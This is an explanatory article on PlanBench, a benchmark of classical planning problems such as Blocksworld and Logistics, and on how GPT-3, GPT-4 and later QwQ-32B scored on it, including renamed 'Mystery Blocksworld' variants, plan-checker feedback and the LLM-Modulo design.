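# PlanBench and the 2022–23 tests of planning in GPT-3 and GPT-4

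## How PlanBench sets and grades a planning problem

PlanBench is a collection of planning problems for testing large language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage will continue. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, built it with colleagues in 2022 and 2023 and used it to test OpenAI's models GPT-3 and GPT-4. In a typical problem, the model reads a description of some coloured blocks on a table and must write a sequence of moves that puts them in a required arrangement. A program then checks the moves. GPT-3 solved almost none of these problems and GPT-4 solved about a third.

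By the middle of 2022, a number of papers had credited language models with reasoning. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) judged the tests behind these claims too simple to support them. The tests included short arithmetic stories, yes-or-no questions of common sense, joining the last letters of two words, and working out whether a coin is still heads up after one person has flipped it and another has not. Tests of planning had a further weakness. Researchers would ask a model how to do something in a kitchen or how to organise a wedding, and a person would decide whether the answer sounded right. A model trained on much of the web has many recipes and wedding checklists in its training data, so a sensible answer may be recalled from them.

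Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, separate two tasks that such questions combine: knowing which actions exist and what they do, and choosing and ordering actions so that none undoes the conditions another needs. Language models have an obvious advantage at the first task because they are trained on so much text. Planning research has mostly taken that knowledge as given and studied the ordering, which is what the group wanted to test.

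### A planning problem in formal terms

They chose the simplest kind of problem in the field, the classical planning problem, in which every action has a certain and known effect. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *PlanBench*, define it as a triple P = ⟨D, I, G⟩: a domain D, an initial state I and a goal G. The domain supplies the kinds of fact that can be true or false, such as one block being on another, together with the available actions. A state is a full account of which facts are true at a given moment. Each action a has a precondition, prec(a), which is the set of facts that must hold before anyone can take it. Its effect has two parts: add(a), the facts it makes true, and del(a), the facts it makes false. If all of prec(a) holds in a state s, the action leads to the state

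s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is the old state with the deleted facts taken out and the added facts put in. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if the precondition of each action holds when its turn comes and every fact in G holds at the end.

Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Blocksworld, the domain behind most of the group's results, has a table, a few blocks and one hand that can hold one block at a time. It has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another block, and stack a block on another block. Unstacking looks like this in PDDL:

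```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

The question marks introduce variables that can stand for any two blocks. To lift x off y, x must be on y, x must be clear (nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it) and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds x, and y is clear. The action deletes the three facts marked `not`.

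### One instance and two valid plans

In PlanBench Valmeekam and colleagues print one instance in full. The red block is on the blue block and the yellow block is on the orange block. Blue and orange are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is a single fact, that orange is on red. The shortest plan has four actions:

| Action | What must hold first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; orange is clear; red is still on blue |
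| Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow and orange are on the table, both clear; red is on blue; the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange; yellow is on the table; red is on blue |
| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange is on red, which is on blue; yellow is on the table; the hand is empty |

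No shorter plan exists. Orange cannot move while yellow sits on it, so the plan needs one action to lift yellow and another to free the hand. It then needs one action to pick orange up from the table and one to place it on red.

GPT-4's six-action plan also starts by moving yellow to the table. It then unstacks red from blue and puts red down, which leaves all four blocks side by side, before picking up orange and stacking it on red. Every action's preconditions hold. The final arrangement differs from the one in the table above because red is on the table instead of on blue, but the goal concerns only orange and red, so the plan is valid and counted as a success. It is not optimal, because red was clear from the start and did not need to be moved.

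Moving every block onto the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up solves any Blocksworld problem whose goal is a set of stacks. A solver that can use extra moves therefore needs no search, only an accurate record of where the blocks are. One answer with a detour cannot show that GPT-4 was following this method, and single successes are weak evidence in general. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave the same instance to GPT-3 in 2022, it produced the four-action plan, although it failed on nearly everything else.

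### From generator to grade

PlanBench creates each instance in PDDL, translates it into English for the prompt, and translates the model's answer back into PDDL. A generator program, of a kind used by the International Planning Competition (a recurring contest between planning programs), produces a random starting state and goal. A planner called Fast Downward, a conventional search program that works from the PDDL description, then finds a plan. Its plans provide the solved examples for the prompts and, where cost matters, the lowest cost to compare with an answer's cost.

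A program then translates the problem into English. The group wrote an English template for each kind of fact and each action, and the program fills in the colours and joins the phrases. The resulting text is stilted, a long list of which blocks are clear and which are on the table, but each phrase corresponds to exactly one fact.

The one-shot prompt gives the rules of the domain, a solved example and the new instance, then ends where the new plan should begin. The group also tried zero-shot prompts, which have no solved example, and prompts written directly in PDDL. In the example that goes with the instance above, blue sits on orange and the goal is to have orange on blue. The example's plan uses the same four verbs in the same order as the shortest plan for the new instance, so a model could succeed by copying the pattern and changing the colours. GPT-4's longer plan does not follow that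 pattern.

PlanBench differs from the kitchen and wedding tests mainly because its prompt includes the rules. These list the four actions, specify when the hand may take each one, define "clear" and describe what changes afterwards. A missing rule therefore cannot explain a model's failure, and actions not on the list, such as sweeping the blocks aside, are not allowed. The grader can check a plan exactly against the rules, whereas a person reading a wedding plan tends to give it the benefit of the doubt. A tester can also add restrictions that everyday experience would not suggest, which makes remembered text about similar situations less useful.

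Blocksworld is familiar even when the prompt states its rules. It has long been used as an example in the planning literature, and words such as "stack" and "on top of" carry their ordinary meaning whatever the rules are. The group made versions with the names replaced for that reason. The rules also changed slightly between papers. The PlanBench prompt includes a line stating that a block is no longer clear once another block sits on it, which a reader of the 2022 prompt had to infer from the definition of "clear".

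An extraction program then translates the model's answer back into formal notation. The model should follow the format of the example, writing one action per line and finishing with an end tag, so that the program can discard any commentary. The program matches each line against the templates, or else takes the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects, so "pick up the orange block" becomes `(pick-up orange)`. In their 2023 experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues took one answer per instance and set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to zero.

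PlanBench grades plans with VAL, a plan-checking program that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox described in 2004. VAL takes the domain, the instance and the plan, and checks whether the plan meets the definition of validity. The plan does not have to match the one the planner found, which is why GPT-4's six actions passed. VAL gives no partial credit, so a long plan with one illegal move near the end fails just as a plan of nonsense does. The group listed a measure of partial correctness as a possible addition.

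Some answers contain no recognisable plan. Valmeekam and colleagues excluded those instances from the evaluation in their 2022 preprint but count them as wrong in PlanBench. The later rule is safer because excluding unusable answers could inflate a model's score if they occurred mostly on hard problems. The change probably made little difference to the published figures, since the 2022 scores already use all 500 instances as the denominator.

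### The eight tasks

Writing a plan is only one of the things PlanBench tests. It has eight task types, each with its own prompt and its own check:

1. In plan generation, the model must write any valid plan for a new instance.
2. In cost-optimal planning, each action has a cost, such as a minute of time, and the model must write a valid plan with the lowest possible total. GPT-4's six-action plan would fail here.
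3. In plan verification, the model reads a plan and must judge whether it is valid, and if it is not, must name the first impossible action with a missing precondition, or else a goal fact that the plan leaves unmet.
4. In reasoning about plan execution, the model reads a starting state and a sequence of possible actions and must write out the state that results.
5. In goal reformulation, the model gets the problem from the solved example again, with the goal facts reordered, or with some of them added or dropped in such a way that the same plan still works.
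6. In plan reuse, the new goal is one that the opening part of the example's plan already reaches.
7. In replanning, something unexpected happens partway through a plan (the block in the hand turns up on top of another block, for instance) and the model must write a new plan from there.
8. In plan generalization, a fixed program with loops or conditions has produced the example plan, and the model must carry the same procedure through more rounds on a new instance.

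Only two of PlanBench's eight tasks, plan generation and cost-optimal planning, are actual planning problems. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the other six as simpler auxiliary tasks. A PlanBench score is therefore hard to interpret unless the task is named. In goal reformulation, the model can copy the example's plan word for word and be right every time, so a high score on that task is no evidence of planning. Most discussion of the benchmark concerns plan generation.

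### The dataset

The main Blocksworld set has 600 instances, which vary in the number of blocks and the length of the shortest plan. Valmeekam and colleagues used only three to five blocks. Five blocks can form just 501 different arrangements of stacks on a table, so a search program can examine every one. The group kept the problems easy so that failures could not be blamed on the long combinatorial searches that people also fail at. Plan generalization needs instances that a repeated procedure can solve, so the group generated another 500 in which the solver keeps adding clear blocks to a stack.

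In the second domain, Logistics, trucks carry packages within a city, aeroplanes carry them between cities, and the goal is to get certain packages to specified places. PlanBench has 285 Logistics instances, while the group's other 2023 paper used 200. Both domains also have renamed versions, which replace the original names with misleading words or random strings but keep the underlying problem the same. Across all tasks, domains and renamings, PlanBench has about 26,250 prompts. Its code can generate more, and a researcher can add a domain by supplying a PDDL description, a problem generator and a set of English templates.

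### Publication history

The work appeared in stages. The June 2022 preprint covered only Blocksworld, had seven task types (plan verification came later), and tested only the base version of GPT-3. In February 2023 the group posted a second paper, which tested language models in three roles: writing plans unaided (the group calls this the autonomous mode), offering guidance to a planner, and working with a person. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models: A Critical Investigation* followed in May 2023 and added GPT-4.

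NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, published two papers by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues from the project in 2023. The *Critical Investigation* appeared in the main conference and PlanBench in the track for datasets and benchmarks. PlanBench is a revised and much enlarged version of the 2022 preprint under a new title. The two versions share an entry on the preprint server arXiv, so a citation of that entry can refer to a test of GPT-3 on 500 instances or a test of GPT-4 on 600, depending on the version.

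## How often GPT-3 and GPT-4 produced a valid plan

In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems from an English prompt with one solved example. GPT-3 had solved six. The table lists the plan-generation scores that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023 for problems with their ordinary names. The models had one attempt at each problem and no outside help.

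| Model | Domain | Prompt | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Blocksworld | English, one-shot | 6 of 600 (1.0%) |
| BLOOM | Blocksworld | English, one-shot | 4 of 250 (1.6%) |
| Instruct-GPT3 | Blocksworld | English, one-shot | 41 of 600 (6.8%) |
| GPT-3.5 | Blocksworld | English, one-shot | 37 of 600 (6.2%) |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | Blocksworld | After training on solved problems | 122 of 600 (20.3%) |
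| GPT-4 | Blocksworld | English, one-shot | 206 of 600 (34.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld | English, zero-shot | 210 of 600 (35.0%) |
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld | English, one-shot with worked steps | 214 of 600 (35.7%) |
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld | PDDL, one-shot | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld | PDDL, zero-shot | 106 of 600 (17.7%) |
| GPT-4 | Logistics | English, one-shot | 28 of 200 (14.0%) |
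| GPT-4 | Logistics | English, zero-shot | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |

Instruct-GPT3 is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, and GPT-3.5 is the model behind the original ChatGPT. BLOOM is an openly released model about the size of GPT-3. The group tested it on fewer problems because every hundred took about 36 hours on eight graphics processors.

Changes to the English prompt made almost no difference to GPT-4. Its three Blocksworld scores, 206, 210 and 214, are closer together than would usually happen by chance. The "worked steps" were a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning along with its answer. For each action in the example, the prompt included the current state, the reason the action was possible and the resulting state. GPT-4 had to write its own plan in the same format.

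Switching from English to PDDL cut the Blocksworld score by half or more. Both prompts describe the same problem, so a solver that used only its structure would do equally well on either. English is far more common than PDDL on the web, which probably explains much of the gap. In Logistics, however, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 one-shot problems in either notation.

### Fine-tuning GPT-3

The group also fine-tuned GPT-3, continuing its training on 1,000 Blocksworld problems paired with their plans. None of these were test problems, and a fifth were set aside for validation. The score rose from 6 to 122 out of 600. Valmeekam and colleagues call the effect limited because the model still failed on four problems in five. But the score rose twentyfold with only about 800 training examples and OpenAI's default settings, and we can't tell from one training set of that size how much further it could have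 risen.

Valmeekam and colleagues reported in February 2023 that a fine-tuned GPT-3 solved 82 of 500 problems when any valid plan would do, and 110 of 500 when the plan had to be optimal. Every optimal plan is also valid, so the harder task should not have the higher score. Something incidental, such as the wording of the prompt, must have changed the scores by several percentage points.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argues that fine-tuning turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory, so even a large gain in score would not prove that the model can plan. Testing the model on problems with more blocks than any in its training set would help show whether it can, since remembered plans would not fit them. The problems in the 2023 test set had at most five blocks.

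### The 3% and 12% averages

The February 2023 abstract summarises these results as an average success rate of about 3% for language models, and the May 2023 abstract gives an average of about 12% for GPT-4. These averages are easy to misread. Neither abstract shows the calculation, but it can be reconstructed from the published tables.

The 3% figure matches the average score of three models on a single domain, Blocksworld, where GPT-3 scored 1.0%, Instruct-GPT3 6.8% and BLOOM 1.6%.

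The 12% is an average over tests of GPT-4 alone. Eight of its runs used English prompts without worked steps. These were a one-shot and a zero-shot run on each of Blocksworld, Logistics and two renamed versions of Blocksworld. In the table in the first version of the May paper, where the 12% first appeared, these runs add up to 487 valid plans in 4,000 attempts, or 12.2%. Later versions report slightly more valid plans for the renamed problems, which raises the total to 498, or 12.45%. Including the worked-step runs would raise the first version's average to 14.5%, so the 12% seems to exclude them.

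GPT-4 solved almost none of the renamed problems, which made up 2,400 of the 4,000 attempts, or 60%. It solved 459 of the other 1,600, or 28.7%. The overall 12% depends heavily on how many renamed problems the group included, so it is a poor guide to how GPT-4 did on ordinary planning problems. It is also a poor comparison with the 3% for GPT-4's predecessors. On the same 600 Blocksworld problems with the same kind of prompt, GPT-4 solved five times as many as Instruct-GPT3 and 34 times as many as GPT-3, while the percentages in the two abstracts differ by a factor of four.

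### The other PlanBench tasks

GPT-4 did better on most of the auxiliary tasks for which PlanBench reports results. In Blocksworld, it correctly judged whether a plan was valid 58.6% of the time, replanned successfully after an unexpected event 48.1% of the time and reused part of an earlier plan 65.3% of the time. The verification score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the plans were valid, because a model that called every plan valid would get that share right.

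In the plan reuse test, the model only has to copy the opening part of the example's plan and stop. GPT-3 solved none of the 600 problems, and Instruct-GPT3 solved 102. In one problem, the correct plan was a single action, lifting the blue block off the orange one. GPT-3 wrote four actions, as many as the example had, and began by lifting the blue block off a block it was not on.

The older models did well only where they could repeat the example's plan in full. GPT-3 solved 460 of 600 problems when only the order of the goal facts changed. Its score fell to 122 when the example had a short goal and the new problem listed the complete final state, even though the plan already in the prompt was still correct.

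GPT-4 was weak at predicting the outcome of a plan, getting the final state right only 31.8% of the time. The grading was strict, since one wrong fact made the whole answer wrong. Even so, the result suggests that GPT-4 often lost track of where the blocks were, which could explain some of its failures to generate valid plans. Worked-step prompts, which had it write out every state, produced only eight more valid plans.

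### The human baseline

Valmeekam and colleagues asked 50 people to solve one Blocksworld problem each, and 39 of them (78%) produced a valid plan. The participants read the same description of the domain as the models and practised on an example first. They wrote a plan in their own words, then matched each step to the closest item on a list of possible actions. The researchers also read the written plans to check for matching mistakes. All 11 failed plans contained an action that was impossible at that point in the plan.

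The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and earned $8.12 an hour. Each started with a 50-cent bonus, which doubled if their plan was valid and dropped to zero if it was not. Of the 39 valid plans, 35 were as short as possible. The group's 70% human baseline for cost-optimal planning appears to come from those 35 out of 50, although nobody had asked the participants for a cost-optimal plan.

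The human success rate comes from only fifty single attempts, so its margin of error is wide (roughly 65% to 87%), but even the low end is far above GPT-4's 34%. Two later groups of unassisted participants did about as well, with 17 of 23 and 39 of 49 people producing valid plans.

The cause of the gap is less certain because people and models worked under different conditions. The instructions recommended pen and paper, and participants could rethink a plan before submitting it. GPT-4 wrote its answer in one pass, usually with no room for notes. The participants also had money at stake. The human baseline covers only Blocksworld, the simplest of the domains, so it doesn't show how people would have done on Logistics.

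### How the plans failed

Valmeekam and colleagues graded GPT-4's plans again under looser rules to see what was wrong with them. One version ignored delete effects, so a fact stayed true once it had become true. For example, the hand would still count as empty while holding a block, so a plan could pick up a second one. Another ignored preconditions, so any action could happen at any time. The most lenient version ignored both.

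Under the most lenient rules, the order of actions no longer matters. If the goal is to have the orange block on the red one, "stack orange on red" is a complete plan, even if other blocks are on top of either one. About 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans still did not reach the goal. Only one action can put a given block on another, so these plans left out a move that the goal nearly states outright.

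This complicates the group's view that language models fail mainly at ordering actions. Many of GPT-4's plans did fail this way, since they passed once the rules were relaxed. The 39% had a more basic fault, because they lacked a necessary move and would not work in any order.

In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues reran the problems that Instruct-GPT3 had solved, with a different solved example in the prompt. Accuracy dropped sharply, which they took as a sign that the model was matching patterns in the example. That is plausible, but some of the drop would have happened anyway. Instruct-GPT3 had solved only 41 of 600 problems, and if it solved many of those by luck, it would fail most of them on a second try with any new prompt. Rerunning the failed problems with the new example would have shown how many the model then solved.

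Valmeekam and colleagues compared all 600 problems with the ones GPT-4 solved and found that it was not reliably better at those with short solutions. They explain this by saying that a language model predicts one word after another in the same way however hard the problem is. That explanation fits poorly with their own results for the older models, since GPT-3 and Instruct-GPT3 solved no problem with five blocks and none whose plan needed more than eight actions. The comparison also covered a narrow range of plan lengths, as most of the problems have a solution of eight actions or fewer. GPT-4 did far worse on Logistics problems, whose plans tend to be much longer, but the two domains differ in other ways too.

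### GPT-4's plans as a starting point

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's plans could be useful even when they were wrong. They gave the plans to LPG, a planner that repairs a draft plan's flaws one at a time until the plan is valid. On Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps when it started from an empty plan, 20.1 from a random plan and 8.9 from GPT-4's plan. In Logistics, the averages were 77.5, 144.4 and 51.3, in the same order. On renamed Blocksworld problems, GPT-4's plans saved no steps compared with an empty plan.

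Part of the Blocksworld saving comes from the roughly one-third of GPT-4's drafts that were already valid. If LPG spent no steps on those, it spent about 13.6 on each of the others, which is only slightly better than starting from an empty plan. The finished plans were also longer, averaging 10.8 actions compared with 8.5 from an empty plan. There was little time to save, since the planner Fast Downward found the shortest plan for these problems in about 0.15 seconds on average.

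Seeing a plan by Instruct-GPT3 before writing their own did not measurably help people. In a first study by Valmeekam and colleagues, 18 of the 22 people who saw such a plan succeeded, compared with 17 of the 23 who did not see one. Four people believed the suggested plan was correct, and two of them submitted it unchanged. The assisted group was no faster and found the task no less demanding.

Valmeekam and colleagues then ran a larger study with suggestions from GPT-4, a much better planner. Of the 48 people given a suggestion, 33 produced a valid plan, compared with 39 of the 49 people without one. The difference was not statistically significant. People with suggestions had done slightly better in the first study and did slightly worse in this one, as one would expect if neither difference reflected a real effect.

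### Error messages from a plan checker

GPT-4 improved a great deal when it received feedback on its errors. The group took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each domain and ran its plans through VAL, the checker used for grading. VAL reported the first action with an unmet precondition, or the part of the goal still missing. GPT-4 then tried again, up to 15 times. It solved 41 of the 50 Blocksworld problems after an average of 3.7 messages and 35 of the 50 Logistics problems after an average of 3.3. It solved five of the 50 renamed Blocksworld problems.

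Progress could be uneven, as in one Logistics problem where two packages and an aeroplane are at the same airport and both packages have to go to another city. GPT-4 began by flying the plane away empty, as the plan in the solved example did. VAL reported that the packages were not where the plane had landed. In its second plan, GPT-4 tried to load them at the first airport after the plane had left, and its third plan was identical to its first. The sixth plan was the first to load the packages before take-off.

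GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 problems (82%) that it had previously failed. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) write that performance in Blocksworld "improves to 82%", which a reader could mistake for the score on the whole set. If GPT-4 had corrected the same share of all 394 failures, its score on the whole set would have been about 88%.

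How much credit GPT-4 deserves for this success is debatable. The group distrusts experiments in which a person keeps prompting a model until it gets the answer right, because the person may be doing the planning. It compares them to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. VAL never suggests an action, so every step of the final plan came from GPT-4. But GPT-4 had up to 15 more tries, and the experiment had no comparison in which it tried again without being told what was wrong, so some of the 41 successes may have come from the extra attempts alone.

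Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati also tested whether GPT-4 could check plans itself, in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023). One copy of GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and another judged them, and VAL then checked the verdict on each final plan. GPT-4's verdict was right for 61 of the 100. It recognised 54 of the 55 valid plans but also approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a plan was valid. A follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), found that self-checking modestly improved results in Blocksworld, but much less than a reliable checker did.

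### LLM-Modulo

These experiments led the group to a general design that it calls LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and outside programs called critics examine it. Some critics check hard requirements, such as whether every action is possible or the plan stays within a budget. Others, which may be language models, judge style. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the cycle repeats until the plan meets all the hard requirements or the attempts run out. Kambhampati and colleagues also want language models to help people write the formal rules that the critics use.

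Any plan this process produces is valid, provided that the critics' rules describe the problem correctly. But the process may not produce a plan, because the language model may never propose a good one, as happened with 45 of the 50 renamed problems.

Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve, which include everything in Blocksworld. They argue for using LLM-Modulo on problems that are hard to state fully in a language like PDDL. They tried it on travel-planning requests in everyday English, for which the best prompting methods had produced an acceptable itinerary only 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5. With critics and up to ten rounds of feedback, the success rate in preliminary tests was about six times the baseline.

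## Mystery Blocksworld: the same problems with the names changed

Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules and problems as Blocksworld, but different names for the actions and facts. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and a block on another block "craves" it. The renamed problems are exactly as easy for a conventional planner as the originals. GPT-4 solved about a third of the originals, but only between 0% and 9% of the renamed ones, depending on the prompt.

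The idea is older than language models. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who gathered the problems for the first International Planning Competition in 1998, included domains with disguised names. Valmeekam and colleagues explain that he wanted to check that the competing planners were domain-independent, meaning that they worked from the formal description alone, without special tricks for familiar domains. *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, from the field's main conference, ICAPS, lists two domains called Mystery and Mprime alongside an ordinary Logistics domain. According to *AIPS Competitions*, an account of the early contests, both were Logistics problems in disguise.

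Kambhampati's group changed the names in Blocksworld to test whether GPT-4's plans came from the rules in the prompt or from what the model had learned about blocks in training.

### How the renaming works

The deceptive version uses ordinary English words with unrelated meanings:

| Blocksworld | Deceptive name |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block | Attack |
| Put down a block | Succumb |
| Stack a block on another | Overcome |
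| Unstack a block from another | Feast |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The block is clear | Province |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand holds the block | Pain |
| One block is on another | Craves |

The blocks also lose their colours and become objects a, b, c and d. With these names, the PDDL definition of unstacking turns into this:

```
(:action feast
  :parameters (?x ?y)
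  :precondition (and (craves ?x ?y) (province ?x) (harmony))
  :effect (and (pain ?x) (province ?y)
               (not (craves ?x ?y)) (not (province ?x)) (not (harmony))))
```

In the instance that GPT-4 solved in six moves under its ordinary names, red, blue, orange and yellow become a, b, c and d. At the start, a craves b and d craves c. Objects b and c are "planet", a and d are "province", and there is harmony. The goal is that c craves a. The shortest plan still has four actions:

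| Renamed action | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feast d from c | Unstack yellow from orange |
| Succumb d | Put down yellow |
| Attack c | Pick up orange |
| Overcome c from a | Stack orange on red |

Renaming can't change which plans are valid, as long as no two things receive the same name. Let r be the function that replaces each old name with its new one. An action's precondition holds in a state s exactly when the renamed precondition holds in r(s). If the action leads from s to s′, then

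r(s′) = (r(s) \ r(del(a))) ∪ r(add(a)),

so the renamed action leads from r(s) to r(s′). Step by step, every valid plan for the original problem becomes a valid plan for the renamed one, and the reverse is also true. The planner LPG behaved accordingly in the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues. Starting from an empty plan, it needed an average of 15.8 search steps on both versions and produced plans of the same average length.

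The randomized version replaces the names with strings of letters and digits, so "pick up" becomes `1jpkithdyjmlikck` and "clear" becomes `aqcjuuehivl8auwt`. These strings have no everyday meaning to mislead a reader, but they are much harder to read and copy.

### GPT-4's scores

The table gives the number of valid plans out of 600 for each type of prompt. A dash means the group published no result for that combination.

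| Prompt | Ordinary names | Deceptive names | Randomized names |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one-shot | 206 | 26 (4.3%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| English, zero-shot | 210 | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |
| English, one-shot with worked steps | 214 | 54 (9.0%) | – |
| PDDL, one-shot | 75 | 17 (2.8%) | – |
| PDDL, zero-shot | 106 | 3 (0.5%) | – |

The older models started with lower scores than GPT-4. With deceptive names, Instruct-GPT3 fell from 41 valid plans to 14, and GPT-3.5 fell from 37 to none, usually answering that the problem had no solution. Instruct-GPT3's score with randomized names is five in the *Critical Investigation* and six in PlanBench, the group's two 2023 papers. PlanBench also misprints the model's score with deceptive names, 14 out of 600, as 0.23% instead of 2.3%. Both papers report the same scores for GPT-4.

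Adding a solved example to the prompt did not raise GPT-4's score on ordinary Blocksworld, and with PDDL prompts the score was lower. But almost all of GPT-4's successes on the renamed problems came from prompts with an example. GPT-4 may have been copying the example's pattern, which fits many Blocksworld problems. The example also shows how to write a plan in an unfamiliar vocabulary, so it would also help a model that could plan but was unsure of the notation.

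Adding worked steps to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on the version with deceptive names from 26 to 54. Valmeekam and colleagues write that this kind of prompting brought no significant improvement, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. Writing out each state seems to have helped GPT-4 a little when the names were unfamiliar, although it still failed on 91% of the problems.

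On the four-block instance above, given random strings and one example, GPT-4 wrote the correct four verbs in the correct order but chose the wrong objects. The verbs were in the same order in the example. In ordinary words, GPT-4 unstacked red from blue, put red down, and then tried to pick up yellow from the table while yellow was still on orange. With the deceptive names, it made the same mistake at the same step.

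The worked-steps attempt is more revealing because GPT-4 had to justify each action. Its first action was to attack object d, which means picking up the yellow block from the table. It correctly listed the three facts that "attack" requires and marked them all as true, but one of them, "planet object d", was missing from the state it had just written out. At the end, it labeled the plan valid.

Feedback from the plan checker VAL rarely helped. GPT-4 solved five of the 50 deceptive problems this way, and those five took an average of seven messages each, about twice as many as in ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 usually couldn't repair a plan even though VAL named the precondition that had failed.

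### The pattern-matching argument

The prompt contains every rule needed to solve the problem, and renaming leaves those rules intact. GPT-4 still did far worse with the new names, so its successes on ordinary Blocksworld depended on the familiar ones. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that those successes were more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning, which "should have been robust" to the change.

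The argument works up to the point about familiar names. GPT-4 clearly wasn't a general planner that could take any set of rules and apply them, which is the standard McDermott set for the competition planners. It is harder to tell whether it was only matching patterns, because familiar names could help a solver in several ways. They might let it recall a similar plan, as the group believes, but they might also make it easier to keep track of the state. A reader who knows what a stack of blocks is can see that the bottom block is not free. A chess player would probably play worse if every piece and move were renamed, but that wouldn't show that the player had never been planning.

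If GPT-4 relied on recall, it might have learned general patterns from the many discussions of Blocksworld on the web, or it might have seen the test problems themselves, which is known as contamination. The group had put the first version of its benchmark on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, in 2022, before Valmeekam and colleagues ran GPT-4 between March and June 2023. In his 2024 essay, Kambhampati presents the renaming as a way to make retrieval from memory less effective.

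Having the test problems in the training data is probably not the main explanation. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff for most of GPT-4's training data, nine months before the benchmark appeared. GPT-4 also failed on two-thirds of the ordinary problems, and its six-action plan for the instance above was not the four-action plan in the benchmark's answer key. But the renaming test can't rule out contamination, since new names would make both memorised answers and general knowledge of Blocksworld useless. Newly generated problems with the ordinary names would have shown which of the two GPT-4 was relying on.

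### Objections to the wording

*LLM generality is a timeline crux*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, cited the near-zero scores on renamed problems as the strongest evidence that larger models would not overcome the failure. One commenter objected that the renamed problems would be much harder for people too. A reply called the problems' wording needlessly ungrammatical and the random strings horrendous for a human reader. It suggested repeating the experiment with natural grammar, and said it was plausible both that models would then do much better and that they wouldn't.

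The complaint about grammar is fair. The ordinary prompt has sentences such as "the red block is clear", while the renamed one has "province object a". Stacking becomes "overcome object c from object a", although "from" suggests taking something away. The ordinary prompt also explains the rules in conversational English, whereas the renamed prompt lists the facts that each action requires, makes true and makes false. These lists are more complete but tiring to read. Anyone comparing the English scores is therefore comparing prompts that differ in more than their names.

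The PDDL prompts avoid most of this problem because their grammar stays the same whatever the names are. GPT-4's score still fell from 75 to 17 with an example and from 106 to 3 without one. Bad English can't explain that drop, though it could explain part of the drop in the English scores. The PDDL result is also ambiguous because Blocksworld is a standard example in PDDL, so the original names may have helped GPT-4 recall definitions and plans it had seen before.

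The group's human participants saw only ordinary Blocksworld, so their results can't show how much of GPT-4's drop reflects a weakness peculiar to language models. A patient person with a pencil could solve the renamed problems by translating words like "attack" into something easier to remember, but the study didn't measure how many people would manage it.

Misleading words might also do more harm than meaningless ones, because a model has to ignore what "attack" and "feast" normally mean. GPT-4's scores give little support to this idea, since it did slightly worse with random strings than with the deceptive words. But long strings are difficult in other ways, so a fair test needs meaningless names that are easy to handle.

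### QwQ-32B with twenty sets of names

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. They used QwQ-32B, an openly released reasoning model from Alibaba, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers gave the model 300 four-block problems with the ordinary names, the original deceptive names and 14 new sets of names, and later added five more sets.

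QwQ solved 96% of the problems with the ordinary names and about a third with the original deceptive ones. Its answers to the renamed problems averaged about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 3,600 for ordinary Blocksworld. The researchers cut each run off at 24,576 tokens, so some runs may have failed because they reached that limit.

The choice of names made a large difference:

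| Names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| Open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| Release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| Prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| Chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| Flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| Attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| Whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
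| Random strings | 65% |

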